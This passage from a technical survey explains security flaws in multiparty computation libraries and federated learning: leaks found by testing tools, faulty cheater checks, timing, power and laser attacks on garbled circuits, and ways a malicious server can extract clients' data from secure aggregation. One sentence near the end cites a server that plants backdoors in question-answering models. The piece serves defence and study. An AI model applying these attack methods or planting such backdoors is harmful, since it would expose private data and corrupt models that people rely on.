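Lin and colleagues report that all the vulnerabilities they found have been confirmed and repaired. The developers of TF-Encrypted and MP-SPDZ dealt with theirs within a week. CrypTen's developers fixed two of the seven vulnerabilities in their library, and the researchers submitted patches for the other five. MP-SPDZ's developers addressed the truncation vulnerability by warning users, because the protocol is fast and leaks only in particular circumstances.

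A fix in the source code doesn't help people who install a package released before it. Safety's *PyPi* (2021), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists 0.9.1 as the latest version of TF-Encrypted. That version dates from early 2023, probably before the developers corrected the constant masks. Checking the function's code is therefore safer than relying on having the latest package.

Two of the twelve leaks, one in TF-Encrypted and one in CrypTen, are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues believe these were the first CVE entries for data leaks in MPC code. The other ten are not listed, so a company that checks its software only against the catalogue would miss them.

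### Memory errors

MPCGuard can also imitate a malicious party by sending malformed messages, then check for crashes. This revealed memory errors in MP-SPDZ and in emp-ot, a library for oblivious transfer. The researchers count seven such errors in MP-SPDZ in their discussion, but their breakdown by library implies four. CVELogic's *csiro multi-protocol_spdz CVE Vulnerabilities* also lists four, all in version 0.3.8.

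MP-SPDZ had four memory-overflow vulnerabilities. One, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-33781* (2024), is in the code that reads incoming messages and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Two others, described in OSV's *CVE-2024-33780* (2024) and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-33783* (2024), are in code for generating oblivious transfers. The fourth is CVE-2024-33782. MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes* explains that the program usually sends a message's length first so that the recipient can reserve enough memory, but an attacker could send data that overflowed the reserved space. MP-SPDZ's *Releases* lists a fix for these overflows in July 2024.

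A crash caused by another party doesn't necessarily expose data, and under security with abort, a cheater can already stop the computation. The error in emp-ot may be more serious, because INCIBE's *CVE-2024-31803* (2024) reports that it could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Such an attacker could read the victim's private inputs directly, whatever protocol the parties used.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-31803* lists no remedy, but Lin and colleagues say that code they submitted to emp-ot fixed the problem. They also alerted the developers of SecretFlow, a framework that reuses parts of emp-ot.

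### What testing can miss

MPCGuard works best on short, simple protocols. When the researchers padded the records with random numbers to ten times their original length, it detected only 7 of the 12 leaks. A complete neural network produces much longer records than a single multiplication, so developers need to test each building block separately, which could miss errors in how the blocks fit together.

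The tool also works poorly on random number generators whose output looks random but is predictable, such as Python's `random` module and the C++ generator `mt19937`. Someone who sees enough of their output can calculate what comes next, but a classifier trained on a few thousand runs is unlikely to learn to do this.

In these experiments, the adversary always controlled the first party and the second party supplied the secrets. A leak visible only to a third party, such as the one in SCSDF's comparison protocol, could go undetected unless the developers repeated the test for each party.

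*DT-SIM* (Bates and Near, 2024) takes a similar approach using property-based testing, which runs a program on many inputs and checks whether a rule ever fails. The rule here is that the messages a party receives should reveal nothing about the other parties' inputs beyond what the output reveals. DT-SIM uses decision trees to predict those inputs, once from everything the party sees and once from only its own input and output. It repeats this many times and uses a statistical test to decide whether the extra information improved the predictions. The result is either "insecure" or "maybe secure", because failing to find a leak doesn't prove that none exists.

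DT-SIM detected several errors that Bates and Near had introduced into two implementations of GMW, a classic protocol for computing on bits. It also flagged nearly all of several hundred randomly generated protocols as insecure. MPCGuard has been more useful so far because it found unknown errors in software already in use. DT-SIM doesn't require specially chosen pairs of secrets, but it needs all data as individual bits, which makes it less convenient for the large numbers used in machine learning.

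Either method needs a test function whose output doesn't reveal the other party's input. If the function is the average of two salaries, each party can work out the other's salary from the result, so even a program that sent both inputs in the clear would pass.

Metamorphic testing can detect incorrect results by changing a program in a way that should have a predictable effect, such as adding zero to a number, and checking whether the output is as expected. The 2024 tool MT-MPC applies this method to MPC compilers, which translate ordinary programs into circuits for the parties to compute. It can reveal a faulty translation, but it would miss CrypTen's unmasked multiplication, which produced correct results.

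Sometimes a wrong result reveals a privacy problem. MP-SPDZ once had an error that made every 64th random bit zero. Its developers noticed only when it caused trouble in initializing the weights of machine-learning models.

### Errors in the checks against cheating

Maliciously secure programs have extra code for detecting cheaters, and this code can contain errors too. MP-SPDZ's list of fixes includes one for a missing initialisation that set the key for tags on binary values to zero. If the key α is zero, the tag αx is zero for every x, so a cheater can change any value without changing its tag.

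*Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complicated error, in which the tag check could reveal the key when a program ran several computations in parallel. For example, if the parties compute modulo 17 with the key α = 7 and a cheater shifts an opened value by 3, the check produces 3α = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, instead of zero. The cheater knows it added 3, so it can solve 3α = 4 modulo 17 to get α = 7.

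A failed check can reveal the key to a cheater, which is harmless if everyone stops as soon as the check fails. But a cheater can wait for the other parties to reveal their parts of the check and then withhold its own. The others don't yet know that the check has failed, and they may still be using the same key in parallel computations. The cheater can then calculate a valid tag for any false value it sends in those computations.

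Two of the three SPDZ implementations that Kyster and colleagues examined were vulnerable to this attack, which let a cheater falsify results and, in some cases, learn private inputs. MP-SPDZ now coordinates the checks across parallel computations, and since a May 2025 release it also deletes the key after a failed check. A November 2024 release added a missing tag check to its truncation protocol, which machine-learning programs use constantly.

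#### Checking too late

Four-server protocols, in which each server holds three of the four pieces of every secret, can leak data if they postpone their checks. Some save time by combining the hashes of many results and comparing them only at the end.

In a simplified example, servers A and B compute x₁y₂ and send the masked result to C, which lacks y₂. C earlier sent A a copy of x₁ that was 8 too high, while B has the correct copy. Modulo 16, A's result is therefore off by 8y₂, which is 0 if y₂ is even and 8 if it is odd. At the end, B sends C a fingerprint of the correct result. C checks whether the fingerprint matches the number it received from A or that number minus 8. C then knows whether y₂ is even or odd and, because it has the other three pieces of y, whether y is even or odd. C may already have this information by the time A discovers the false copy.

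*When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (2026) presents similar attacks on Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, and shows that an imprecise description of SWIFT could lead to the same problem. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Fantastic Four in MP-SPDZ 0.4.2 by changing one server's behaviour. Designers had copied the vulnerable check from earlier work without noticing the flaw. A joint check fixes all four protocols with little extra work. MP-SPDZ lists a fix for its four-server protocol and credits Brüggemann and Schneider with finding the problem.

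The published version of Fantastic Four therefore doesn't provide the malicious security its designers claimed. The risk extends beyond these protocols. *To Catch a Cheater* (Baum, 2026), which studies ORQ, a system for analysing private databases, notes that many implementations combine their checks in this way.

Developers have had no central place to learn about such errors. In June 2026, ZK/SEC's *New on mpcsec.org* (2026) announced a searchable public collection of MPC bugs from deployed systems, audits and disclosures.

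### Weaknesses in oblivious transfer

Some libraries that follow their specifications are still at risk because of the cryptography that supplies their random numbers. Parties often use oblivious transfer to generate Beaver triples and to hand over garbled-circuit keys, so a neural network can need millions of transfers. Because running each one from scratch would be slow, the parties run a small number and extend them into as many as they need.

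In the most common method of oblivious transfer extension, the sender uses one secret string Δ for all the transfers and a separate string q for each. It masks the first message with a hash of q and the second with a hash of q ⊕ Δ, which is q with its bits flipped wherever Δ has a 1. The receiver holds whichever of the two strings matches its choice, so it can unmask only one message. If it learned Δ, it could calculate the other string and read both messages in every transfer. A client could then get both keys for each of its input bits and run a garbled circuit on many inputs instead of one.

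#### Hashing with a fixed AES key

Many libraries calculate these hashes with AES, an encryption method that modern processors run very quickly. They use one fixed, public key because setting up a new key for each hash would take time. In *Efficient and Secure Multiparty Computation from Fixed-Key Block Ciphers* (2020), Guo, Katz and colleagues surveyed such implementations and found that most used AES in a way that had no matching security proof, and that many were open to actual attacks.

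Anyone who knows the key can run AES backwards. If a library used plain AES as its hash, the receiver might be able to guess the message it hadn't chosen in one transfer, perhaps because it was a standard header. The receiver could then subtract this guess from the masked message to get the hash, and decrypt the hash to get the sender's other string. Comparing that string with its own would reveal Δ, which would let the receiver unmask both messages in all the other transfers.

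A simple remedy is to combine the output of AES with its input so nobody can run the calculation backwards. This is enough for some protocols, but others need a second AES operation and a different number for each hash. Guo and colleagues proved which constructions are safe for which purposes and found that some were faster than existing ones.

#### A flawed proof for KOS

A malicious receiver can try to learn Δ by sending inconsistent data during the extension. KOS, a protocol that Keller, Orsini and Scholl published in 2015, adds a check to prevent this. In 2022, Roy showed that the security proof for KOS was wrong.

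A faulty proof doesn't necessarily mean an attack exists. In *On the Security of KOS*, Diamond later proved that the KOS protocol becomes secure as its security parameter grows. But his proof gives a concrete guarantee only when this parameter is around 5,000, whereas systems typically use 128. He also found evidence that a better result would require radically new ideas.

In August 2022, MP-SPDZ's developers switched to the protocol Roy proposed in *SoftSpokenOT*, citing the unclear security of KOS. The new protocol also sends less data than the standard oblivious-transfer extension method. The flaw in the proof of the KOS check didn't affect programs that assume semi-honest parties, because they don't depend on that check.

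#### The broken Silver codes

Silent oblivious transfer reduces communication much further. The parties exchange short seeds and expand them locally into long strings of related random numbers. Each party starts with a long string of almost all zeros, and a public code mixes it into a shorter one that should look random. This relies on learning parity with noise (LPN), a stronger assumption than ordinary extension needs.

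The code must make every combination of output bits depend on many input bits. Suppose the starting string has a million bits, 100 of which are 1, and an attacker finds a combination of output bits that depends on only ten input bits. Those ten bits are all 0 about 99.9% of the time, so the combination is nearly always 0, whereas in a truly random string it would be 0 half the time.

Silver, a family of codes published in 2021, was designed to make this expansion very fast. Its designers relied on experiments to argue that no such short combinations existed. In 2023, Raghuraman, Rindal and Tanguy found short combinations that led to practical attacks. They advised against using Silver and proposed expand-convolute codes, for which they proved that short combinations are very unlikely.

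The file names in the memory-error reports show that MP-SPDZ contains an implementation of silent oblivious transfer. Silent transfer can use various error-correcting codes, so its presence doesn't mean that MP-SPDZ was vulnerable. A developer who uses it has to check which code the library selects. Tests like MPCGuard would be unlikely to detect a weak code, since the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know which bits to combine.

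## Timing, power and fault attacks

Even if a library has no programming errors, someone who can time the machine running it, measure its power consumption or disturb its chip may learn what the protocol is supposed to hide. Since 2023, researchers have published at least four such attacks on garbled circuits, but they tried only one on a neural network, which had 100 weights.

### What security proofs leave out

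Under the simulation-based definition of security, a simulator has to reproduce a party's view, which includes messages but not running times or power consumption. Two programs that send identical messages are therefore equally secure under this definition, even if one takes longer whenever a secret bit is 1.

A chip's power consumption depends on the data it processes because changing bits uses energy. The power it draws while handling a number often roughly follows how many of that number's bits are 1. The signal is weak, so attackers usually measure the power used during hundreds or thousands of encryptions under the same key and average out the noise.

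The parties use each garbled circuit only once, which seems to protect it from side-channel attacks that need more than one recording. Levi and Hazay (2023) showed in *Garbled Circuits from an SCA Perspective* that a popular optimisation called FreeXOR weakens this protection by using the same secret in every gate.

### How FreeXOR works

The party that prepares a garbled circuit is the garbler, and the party that runs it is the evaluator. The two random keys for each wire are also called labels and are usually 128 bits long. To encrypt a row of a gate's table, many libraries first combine the input labels A and B with a public gate number T into K = 2A ⊕ 4B ⊕ T. The encrypted row is

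AES(K) ⊕ K ⊕ C,

where C is the output label and AES uses a fixed public key. Each label also carries a random bit that tells the evaluator which row to open, so it decrypts only one row per gate.

With FreeXOR, the garbler picks one secret offset Δ for the whole circuit. The label for 1 on any wire is the label for 0 XORed with Δ. The table shows an XOR gate with four-bit labels and Δ = 1011.

| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
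|---|---|---|
| First input | 0110 | 1101 |
| Second input | 0011 | 1000 |
| Output | 0101 | 1110 |

If the inputs are 1 and 0, the evaluator computes 1101 ⊕ 0011 = 1110, which is the output label for 1. If both are 1, the two offsets cancel and the result is 0101, the label for 0. XOR gates therefore need no encrypted table.

The offset Δ has to stay secret. An evaluator that learned it could calculate the other label on every wire and open all four rows of an AND gate. Three rows would contain the same output label, and the row with a different label would be the one for inputs 1 and 1. The evaluator could then work out both input bits by comparing that row with the one it was meant to open.

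Many libraries also use half-gates, which split each AND gate into two parts and require sending only two ciphertexts per gate. Each part encrypts the labels of one input wire.

### Recovering the offset from power measurements

Levi and Hazay's attacker measures the power consumption of the garbler's chip and intercepts the labels the garbler sends for its own inputs. The attacker doesn't know whether an intercepted label stands for 0 or 1. But the garbler has to encrypt rows under both labels of each wire, so some of its AES operations use the intercepted label combined with Δ.

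The attacker recovers Δ one byte at a time. For each of a byte's 256 possible values, it predicts the intermediate results in the first round of AES, counts their 1 bits and checks how well the counts fit the measured power. Every AND gate at the garbler's inputs provides another measurement of the same Δ, and each AES operation leaks the same intermediate value at many moments. XOR gates at the inputs would block the attack by mixing the known labels with unknown ones from the evaluator.

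Levi and Hazay report that the attack succeeds 65% to 70% of the time with eight suitable AND gates. Their graphs show success rates for 8-bit or 16-bit pieces of Δ, so recovering all 128 bits could take further guessing. With only three gates, the attack reduced the uncertainty about Δ from 128 bits to about 48, or some 280 trillion possibilities, which a well-equipped attacker could search.

The researchers also attacked a real 32-bit processor running AES in software. An attacker with only a general model of power consumption did poorly, while one who had first studied a similar chip did much better. The researchers assumed that the power recordings were perfectly aligned and, in their main tests, that the attacker knew which recordings matched the useful table rows. They did not test a neural network.

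Combining A and B before encryption blocks this attack, because the attacker can't predict the AES input without knowing the evaluator's label. Half-gates encrypt the labels separately, so they may lack this protection. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude in *Leakage-Resilience of Circuit Garbling* that no existing scheme that uses FreeXOR is secure once the garbler's chip leaks.

Levi and Hazay consider their attack impossible against the evaluator, which never computes with Δ. However, Li and colleagues point out that the garbler knows both labels for each of the evaluator's input bits. If the evaluator's chip leaked a single bit where those labels differ, the garbler could tell which label the evaluator holds. In systems such as Delphi, where the server is the garbler, this could reveal the client's share of a hidden value. The server could then add its own share to recover the value.

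### Timing the garbler

*Time Is Money, Friend!* (Hashemi, Forte and Ganji) describes Goblin, a timing attack that recovers the garbler's input from one run. The attacker must be able to run code on the garbler's machine but needs no administrator rights. The attacker could be a cloud provider or another customer sharing the processor.

The attack exploits code that does extra work for one value of an input bit. JustGarble, an early garbling library, combines a label with Δ only if the bit is 1. The difference in running time is tiny when Δ is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker therefore keeps filling the cache with other data, so that the processor has to fetch Δ from slower main memory. After correcting for some types of gate taking longer than others, the attacker uses a clustering algorithm to sort the gates' running times into two groups, and takes the group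 containing the longest time to represent 1.

Hashemi and colleagues tested JustGarble, TinyGarble and Obliv-C on standard circuits for AES encryption, SHA-3 hashing, addition, multiplication and Hamming distance. They report recovering more than 90% of input bits correctly on average, and around 97% for most circuits with 100,000 random inputs. Without the cache-filling step, the recovery rate could fall to nearly 50% for JustGarble and Obliv-C, no better than guessing, but TinyGarble remained vulnerable.

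These rates may overstate what an outside attacker could achieve, because the researchers inserted timers into the libraries' code, directly before and after the function that garbles a gate. A real attacker would have to work out when the garbling of each gate began and ended.

The researchers didn't test a neural network. In a Delphi-style system, the garbler's input to each ReLU includes the server's share of a hidden value, so a client that learned this share could add its own share to recover the value. But a few wrong bits can make a share useless. If errors were independent, an attack with 90% accuracy per bit would recover all 32 bits of a share about 3% of the time, and an attack with 97% accuracy would do so about 38% of the time.

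An automated check for branches that depend on secrets found 11 in JustGarble, four in Obliv-C, and four or seven in TinyGarble, depending on the optimisation. It found none in EMP-toolkit or ABY, two other widely used libraries. The researchers reported the branches to the affected libraries' developers.

### Matching the two parties' encryptions

Shen and Jin (2024), in *Reading It like an Open Book*, found a different weakness in EMP-toolkit, ABY, JustGarble, TinyGarble, Obliv-C, ABY3 and MOTION. In all seven, the garbler encrypts the rows of a gate in an order that depends on the secret values the rows represent.

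For example, a garbler might always encrypt the rows for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The evaluator later opens one row by repeating one of the garbler's four AES operations on the same data. An attacker who records both chips' power consumption can look for the matching pair. If the evaluator's operation matches the garbler's third, the inputs are 1 and 0.

The attacker must know the circuit and have similar devices to practise on, but doesn't need to see any messages. It can read the inputs of every AND gate, including those deep inside the circuit. With FreeXOR, it can't read XOR gates directly, because they involve no encryption.

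| Test | Gates tested | Correct row identified |
|---|---|---|
| AES in software, one processor playing both parties | 2,000 | 100% |
| AES in software, two different processors | 5,000 | 100% |
| AES in hardware, two programmable chips | 20,000 | 79.6% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The hardware test used voltage sensors built into the programmable chips to imitate a cloud customer spying on another customer who uses the same chip. The correct row was among the two best guesses 94.5% of the time. The attacker can also tell which guesses are least reliable and use the known circuit to correct them.

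Shen and Jin tested isolated gates with random labels, not a complete circuit or a neural network, and assumed aligned recordings. The processors were small ARM chips running AES as ordinary software, whereas garbling libraries on servers often use built-in AES instructions. Shen and Jin say that a modern processor might require additional measurement techniques.

If the attack worked on a full private inference system, it could expose the values inside the network. A typical ReLU circuit finishes by ANDing each bit of the value with a bit that indicates whether the value is positive, so the inputs to these AND gates include the value itself.

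The attack also undermines the assumption that the parties don't collude. Two independent companies may rent machines from the same cloud provider, which could measure both machines without either company's cooperation. Some designs run the garbler and evaluator on the same processor, which makes it easier for the platform's owner to record both.

### Changing instructions with a laser

In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues attacked a garbled neural network by using a laser to change the instructions on the evaluator's chip. The attacker is a client who has physical access to the device running the network and wants to steal the weights. The client has to know the chip's layout and expose the silicon, which in the experiment meant removing the fan and heat spreader.

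In one fault attack, the client enters only zeros. Normally, the network multiplies a weight by zero using AND operations, which gives zero. On the processor used in the attack, the instruction codes for AND and XOR are 000110 and 000111, so flipping the last bit turns AND into XOR. Because 0 ⊕ w = w, the result is then the weight w.

For earlier layers, the client also has to stop ReLU from erasing negative values. Flipping three bits changes a subtraction into an OR, so ReLU passes every number through unchanged. The client can then work backwards through the network, as in the attacks that shift secret shares.

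Hashemi and colleagues calculated that attacking a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output needs 100,480 queries, one per weight, and 200,832 faults. They built a much smaller network with five inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and ten outputs. They used the laser to change an instruction in the last layer and extracted a weight. Every fault they attempted worked, and the device recovered afterwards. For the hidden layers, they only simulated faults.

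The attack may not work against a separate, honest garbler, because an evaluator that replaces an AND with an XOR should get a label that the garbler never prepared for that output wire. Decoding that label should fail or produce a meaningless bit. The researchers found that the label matched the expected result, but they checked it against values from their own garbling software. It is unclear whether it would still match if another machine had garbled the circuit in advance. A client that evaluates the circuit on its own computer could also swap the instructions in software, so a protocol that is secure against malicious evaluators should already account for such a swap.

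Cut-and-choose, a common defence against malicious garblers, wouldn't help in either case. The evaluator opens some of the garbled circuits to check that the garbler built them correctly, but nobody checks how the evaluator runs the rest.

### What protection costs

Some defences add almost no overhead because they only change the order or structure of the code, while protecting every operation inside a chip adds much more.

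| Defence | What it protects against | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always computing both labels | Goblin | Slower than computing one, but no figure |
| Encrypting rows in random order | Matching the two parties' encryptions | Almost none |
| Masking | Power analysis | 2 to 10 times the unprotected cost |
| Refreshing labels without FreeXOR | Power analysis of the garbler | 5 to 60 times faster than masked half-gates |
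| Random delays or fault-tolerant protocols | Laser faults | Not measured |

A library can randomise the row order by sorting the rows by the random bit already attached to each label. One of Obliv-C's two garbling functions does this, but the more commonly used one doesn't. Restricting access to accurate timers would be a weaker defence against Goblin, because an attacker can make a clock from a program that counts continuously, and some legitimate software needs those timers.

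Masking splits each value inside a chip into random shares, much as MPC splits values between parties. Levi and Hazay put the overhead of masking at 2 to 10 times, while Li and colleagues say that strong protection can slow a cryptographic operation by orders of magnitude.

Li and colleagues instead limit how often the garbler uses each secret. Dropping FreeXOR isn't enough, because the garbler still uses a wire's labels repeatedly when the wire feeds many gates. In a ReLU, for example, the sign bit goes to one AND gate for every bit of the number. Their scheme gives each of these connections its own pair of labels.

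On an AES circuit with a 2 Gbit/s connection, the scheme was 60 times faster than masked half-gates if the processor had AES instructions and 5 times faster otherwise. But XOR gates again require the garbler to send data, which makes the scheme less attractive on slow networks. These ratios also don't show how its speed compares with that of ordinary, unprotected garbling. The scheme leaves the evaluator unprotected, which Li and colleagues describe as the most important open problem.

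Hashemi and colleagues suggest defending against laser faults by encoding instructions so that their codes differ in several bits and a single bit flip can't turn AND into XOR. Another option is a protocol such as TinyLEGO, in which a fault anywhere along a path invalidates the later labels, but this would need much more communication. Garbling the function as well as the data would hide which operation to attack, but the researchers consider the overhead enormous.

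### Secret sharing, graphics processors and network traffic

As of late 2026, no side-channel attack on a secret-sharing framework or on MPC running on graphics processors appears to have been widely known to be demonstrated. Secret sharing has some natural protection, because additions and multiplications usually follow the same steps for every value, and one server's power consumption can reveal only its own random-looking shares. An attacker who could measure all the servers might combine the results, so hosting them with one cloud provider would be risky here too.

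Secure hardware has its own side channels. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) studied their own platform, which uses protected areas of server processors instead of MPC to analyse data from many clients. They found several side channels that an insider could use to get around the platform's differential privacy guarantees. Differential privacy could mitigate two of them, and the platform's open-source library now includes one of those fixes.

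Network traffic can reveal a model's architecture. Suppose three servers use replicated sharing with 64-bit numbers. For a matrix multiplication, each server can sum the terms for an output before sending anything, so it sends eight bytes per output. For a layer with 1,000 outputs, each server sends 8,000 bytes, not counting truncation and other overhead. Encrypting the connection hides the contents of these messages but not their size, so an eavesdropper who knew the protocol could estimate the width of each layer.

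This follows from how the protocols work and is not a demonstrated attack. It also wouldn't break the usual guarantee between the two parties. In SecMoE, Shen and colleagues treat the whole architecture as public, including the number of layers and experts and the size and type of each layer. A company that wants to hide its architecture from outsiders would have to pad messages to standard sizes and control their timing, which means sending and computing more than the model needs. Systems that drop tokens or stop early have a more serious problem, because their traffic can also reveal something about the client's input.

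## Secure aggregation in federated learning

Federated learning proceeds in rounds. A server sends the current model to a group of clients, and each client trains it briefly on its own data. Each client then returns an update, either a gradient or a new set of weights, and the server averages the updates to improve the model.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that when a phone keyboard is learning to predict the next word, a user's latest update sometimes exposes individual words the user typed. Their protocol, developed at Google, shows the server only the sum of the group's updates. The server may still learn that somebody in the group typed a word, but not who.

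Most of the attacks described here work without breaking the cryptography, by exploiting the server's control over the model that clients train and over which clients take part.

### How the masks cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, clients A, B and C might work modulo 16, with masks of 9 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and 13 for B and C.

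| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 9 + 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | − 9 + 13 | 7 |
| C | 4 | − 6 − 13 | 1 |

The three numbers sent add up to 12, which is 5 + 3 + 4. Each one looks random on its own. A real update has thousands or millions of entries, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into a mask for every entry.

Phones often lose their connection. If C disconnects before sending its number, the server has 4 + 7 = 11, but A's and B's updates add up to 8. The difference comes from the masks they share with C, which add up to 6 + 13 = 19, or 3 modulo 16. To make the masks recoverable, each client gives the others Shamir shares of the secret key behind its masks. If enough clients remain, they send the server their shares of C's key, and the server recalculates C's masks and removes them.

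This creates a new problem if C was only slow. When C's masked update, 1, arrives, the server already knows both masks and computes 1 + 6 + 13 = 20, or 4 modulo 16, which is C's update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second, private mask and share its seed in the same way. For each client, the server may request shares of either the key (if the client dropped out) or the private seed (if it didn't), and an honest client never reveals shares of both.

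A malicious server could tell some clients that a client had dropped out and others that it hadn't. To prevent this, the clients sign the list of survivors and continue only if enough of them signed the same list. With a threshold above half, two different lists can't both get enough signatures. If the server may also collude with some clients, the threshold has to exceed two thirds. In a round of 300 clients, for example, the minimum threshold is 201, which tolerates 99 colluding clients and ensures that every sum includes at least 102 honest ones.

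Dropouts are the main computational burden. In the version that assumes semi-honest parties, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server needed 4.9 seconds of computation if every client stayed and almost seven minutes if 30% dropped out. A later Google protocol, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, greatly reduces the work per client in large groups.

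### Sending clients different models

The security proof treats the clients' updates as fixed inputs, but each update depends on the model the server sent. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can use this dependence to extract one client's update from the sum, however many clients take part.

The server sends the real model to the victim, A, and a sabotaged one to everyone else. In the sabotaged model, every ReLU receives zero or a negative number whatever the data, for example because the weights before it are all zero. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. B and C follow the protocol correctly and send masked zeros:

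| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 9 + 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | − 9 + 13 | 4 |
| C | 0 | − 6 − 13 | 13 |

The sum is 21, or 5 modulo 16, which is A's update. If the clients return new weights instead of gradients, B and C return the sabotaged weights unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum. This trick can suppress every gradient except that of the last layer's biases, and Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed training images without using that gradient.

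A has no way to notice anything wrong, but B and C could notice that their gradients are zero, which almost never happens in honest training. If they then refused to continue, too few clients would remain for the server to unmask the sum.

Pasquini and colleagues also developed a version of the attack that is much harder to detect. The server trains the victim's model so that two chosen parameters get a nonzero gradient only if a particular record is in the victim's batch. It sends the other users a nearly normal model in which only those two parameters always get a zero gradient. The server can then tell from the summed gradients for these parameters whether the victim's batch contains the record.

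In tests on ResNet-20 with three image datasets, the two parameters always reacted when the target image was present. False alarms, usually caused by similar images, became more common in larger batches, but overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and never fell below 96%. Two dead parameters are hard to notice because honest gradients also contain many zeros, especially late in training.

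#### Binding the masks to the model

The clients can prevent both attacks by calculating each mask from the shared seed and the model they received, or a hash of it. If two clients have the same model, they get the same mask and it cancels. In the example, A has a different model from B and C. Suppose A still calculates 9 and 6, but B gets 2 for its mask with A and C gets 12. They now send 4, 11 and 7, which add up to 6 modulo 16 instead of 5, and the masks that don't cancel hide A's update.

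This adds no messages. Alternatively, the clients can sign hashes of their models and compare them through the server, which may take an extra round. Both methods need a trusted directory of the clients' public keys. Neither method suits asynchronous federated learning, where the server deliberately combines updates to different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues left that case open, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists model inconsistency as a threat.

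### Planting a layer that separates the records

Checking that everyone has the same model doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same malicious model. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues added a layer that sorts records into narrow bins, so that the server can extract individual records from the sum of the clients' updates.

Every neuron in the layer measures the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different threshold. A neuron passes on a signal only for images brighter than its threshold, so only those images contribute to its gradient. Suppose A, B and C each have one two-pixel image, (1, 3), (4, 6) and (7, 9), with average brightness 2, 5 and 8. For simplicity, assume that each contributing image adds its pixel values to the neuron's weight gradient and 1 to the bias gradient.

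| Neuron's threshold | Images above it | Summed weight gradient | Summed bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | (12, 18) | 3 |
| 4 | B, C | (11, 15) | 2 |
| 7 | C | (7, 9) | 1 |

The server subtracts the second row from the first and gets (1, 3), A's image. Subtracting the third row from the second gives (4, 6), B's image, and the third row is C's image. In a real network, each image's contribution is scaled by an unknown factor, which the server removes by dividing by the difference in the bias gradients. The server gets exact copies of the images but doesn't learn whose they are.

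The attack fails for images that share a bin. Fowl and colleagues calculated that 156 bins should be enough to recover over half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. Larger groups require more bins. If 100 clients each contribute 64 images and the bins are equally likely, the server needs about 9,200 bins for an image to have an even chance of being alone in its bin. For images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a layer with that many bins would have about 1.4 billion weights, which would be hard to hide in an image classifier for phones. A server that wants only one image can instead make a single narrow bin.

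Pasquini and colleagues consider the attack less practical than their own, because it requires some knowledge of the data and a fully connected layer at the start of an image network, where designers don't normally put one. On the first objection, Fowl and colleagues point out that the server needs only the distribution of one quantity, which it can estimate from a small sample. They also note that the server could shuffle the bins and add meaningless neurons to make the layer harder to recognise. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) studies how to detect models that a malicious server has manipulated in such ways.

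*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a cryptographic defence in which a committee of decryptors helps the server unmask an entry of the sum only if at least t honest clients contributed to it. With t = 2, the server in the model-inconsistency example would get nothing, because only A's entry is nonzero.

This defence seems to have two gaps. In the table above, a threshold of two would withhold the third row but release the first two, and the difference between those two is A's image. The protocol also reveals to the server and the committee which entries of each client's update are nonzero. The hidden membership test by Pasquini and colleagues depends on that information, so a server might be able to run it on every client at once without sending them different models.

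### Whether an honest sum hides a client

Even if the server follows the protocol, the sum may not hide one client's update among the others. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* with a guessing game. The server knows two possible updates, sees one sum, and must decide which of the two a particular client submitted.

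The server treats the other clients' updates as noise. It simulates training to learn what that noise usually looks like, then checks which candidate fits the sum better. The experiments used one-layer networks trained on census records (210 parameters) and handwritten digits (7,850 parameters), with 60, 70 or 90 clients per round. The server could keep both of its error rates as low as 0.5% on the census records and even lower on the digits. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference.

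Secure aggregation hides a client poorly because an update has so many entries. Each entry of the sum gives the server a little evidence, and the evidence adds up. Ngo and colleagues measure how far apart two candidates are, relative to the noise, by a number Δ. For the two most different updates within a given size limit, they expect

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. If Δ is 1, a server that balances its two kinds of error is wrong about 31% of the time. If it is 4, the server is wrong about 2% of the time. Keeping Δ at 1 requires at least four other clients per parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need four million clients in every round.

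The game favours the server, which already has both candidates, and the researchers picked the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Finding out whether one ordinary record was in a client's data would be harder, because the two updates would differ much less. But the game also favours the clients, since it uses only the first round and assumes that their data are independent. The result shows that summing updates doesn't always hide the individual ones, but it doesn't give the success rate of a realistic attack.

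An earlier experiment does not contradict this, because its attacker saw one client's masked update rather than the sum. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that membership inference under secure aggregation in that test was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The result confirms that the masks work but does not measure what the sum reveals.

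Sums of updates to language models also contain information an attacker can use. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that plants backdoors in question-answering models without any training data of its own. The server infers what the clients' data look like from their gradients, and can still do so when it sees only the aggregate.

#### Subtracting one sum from another

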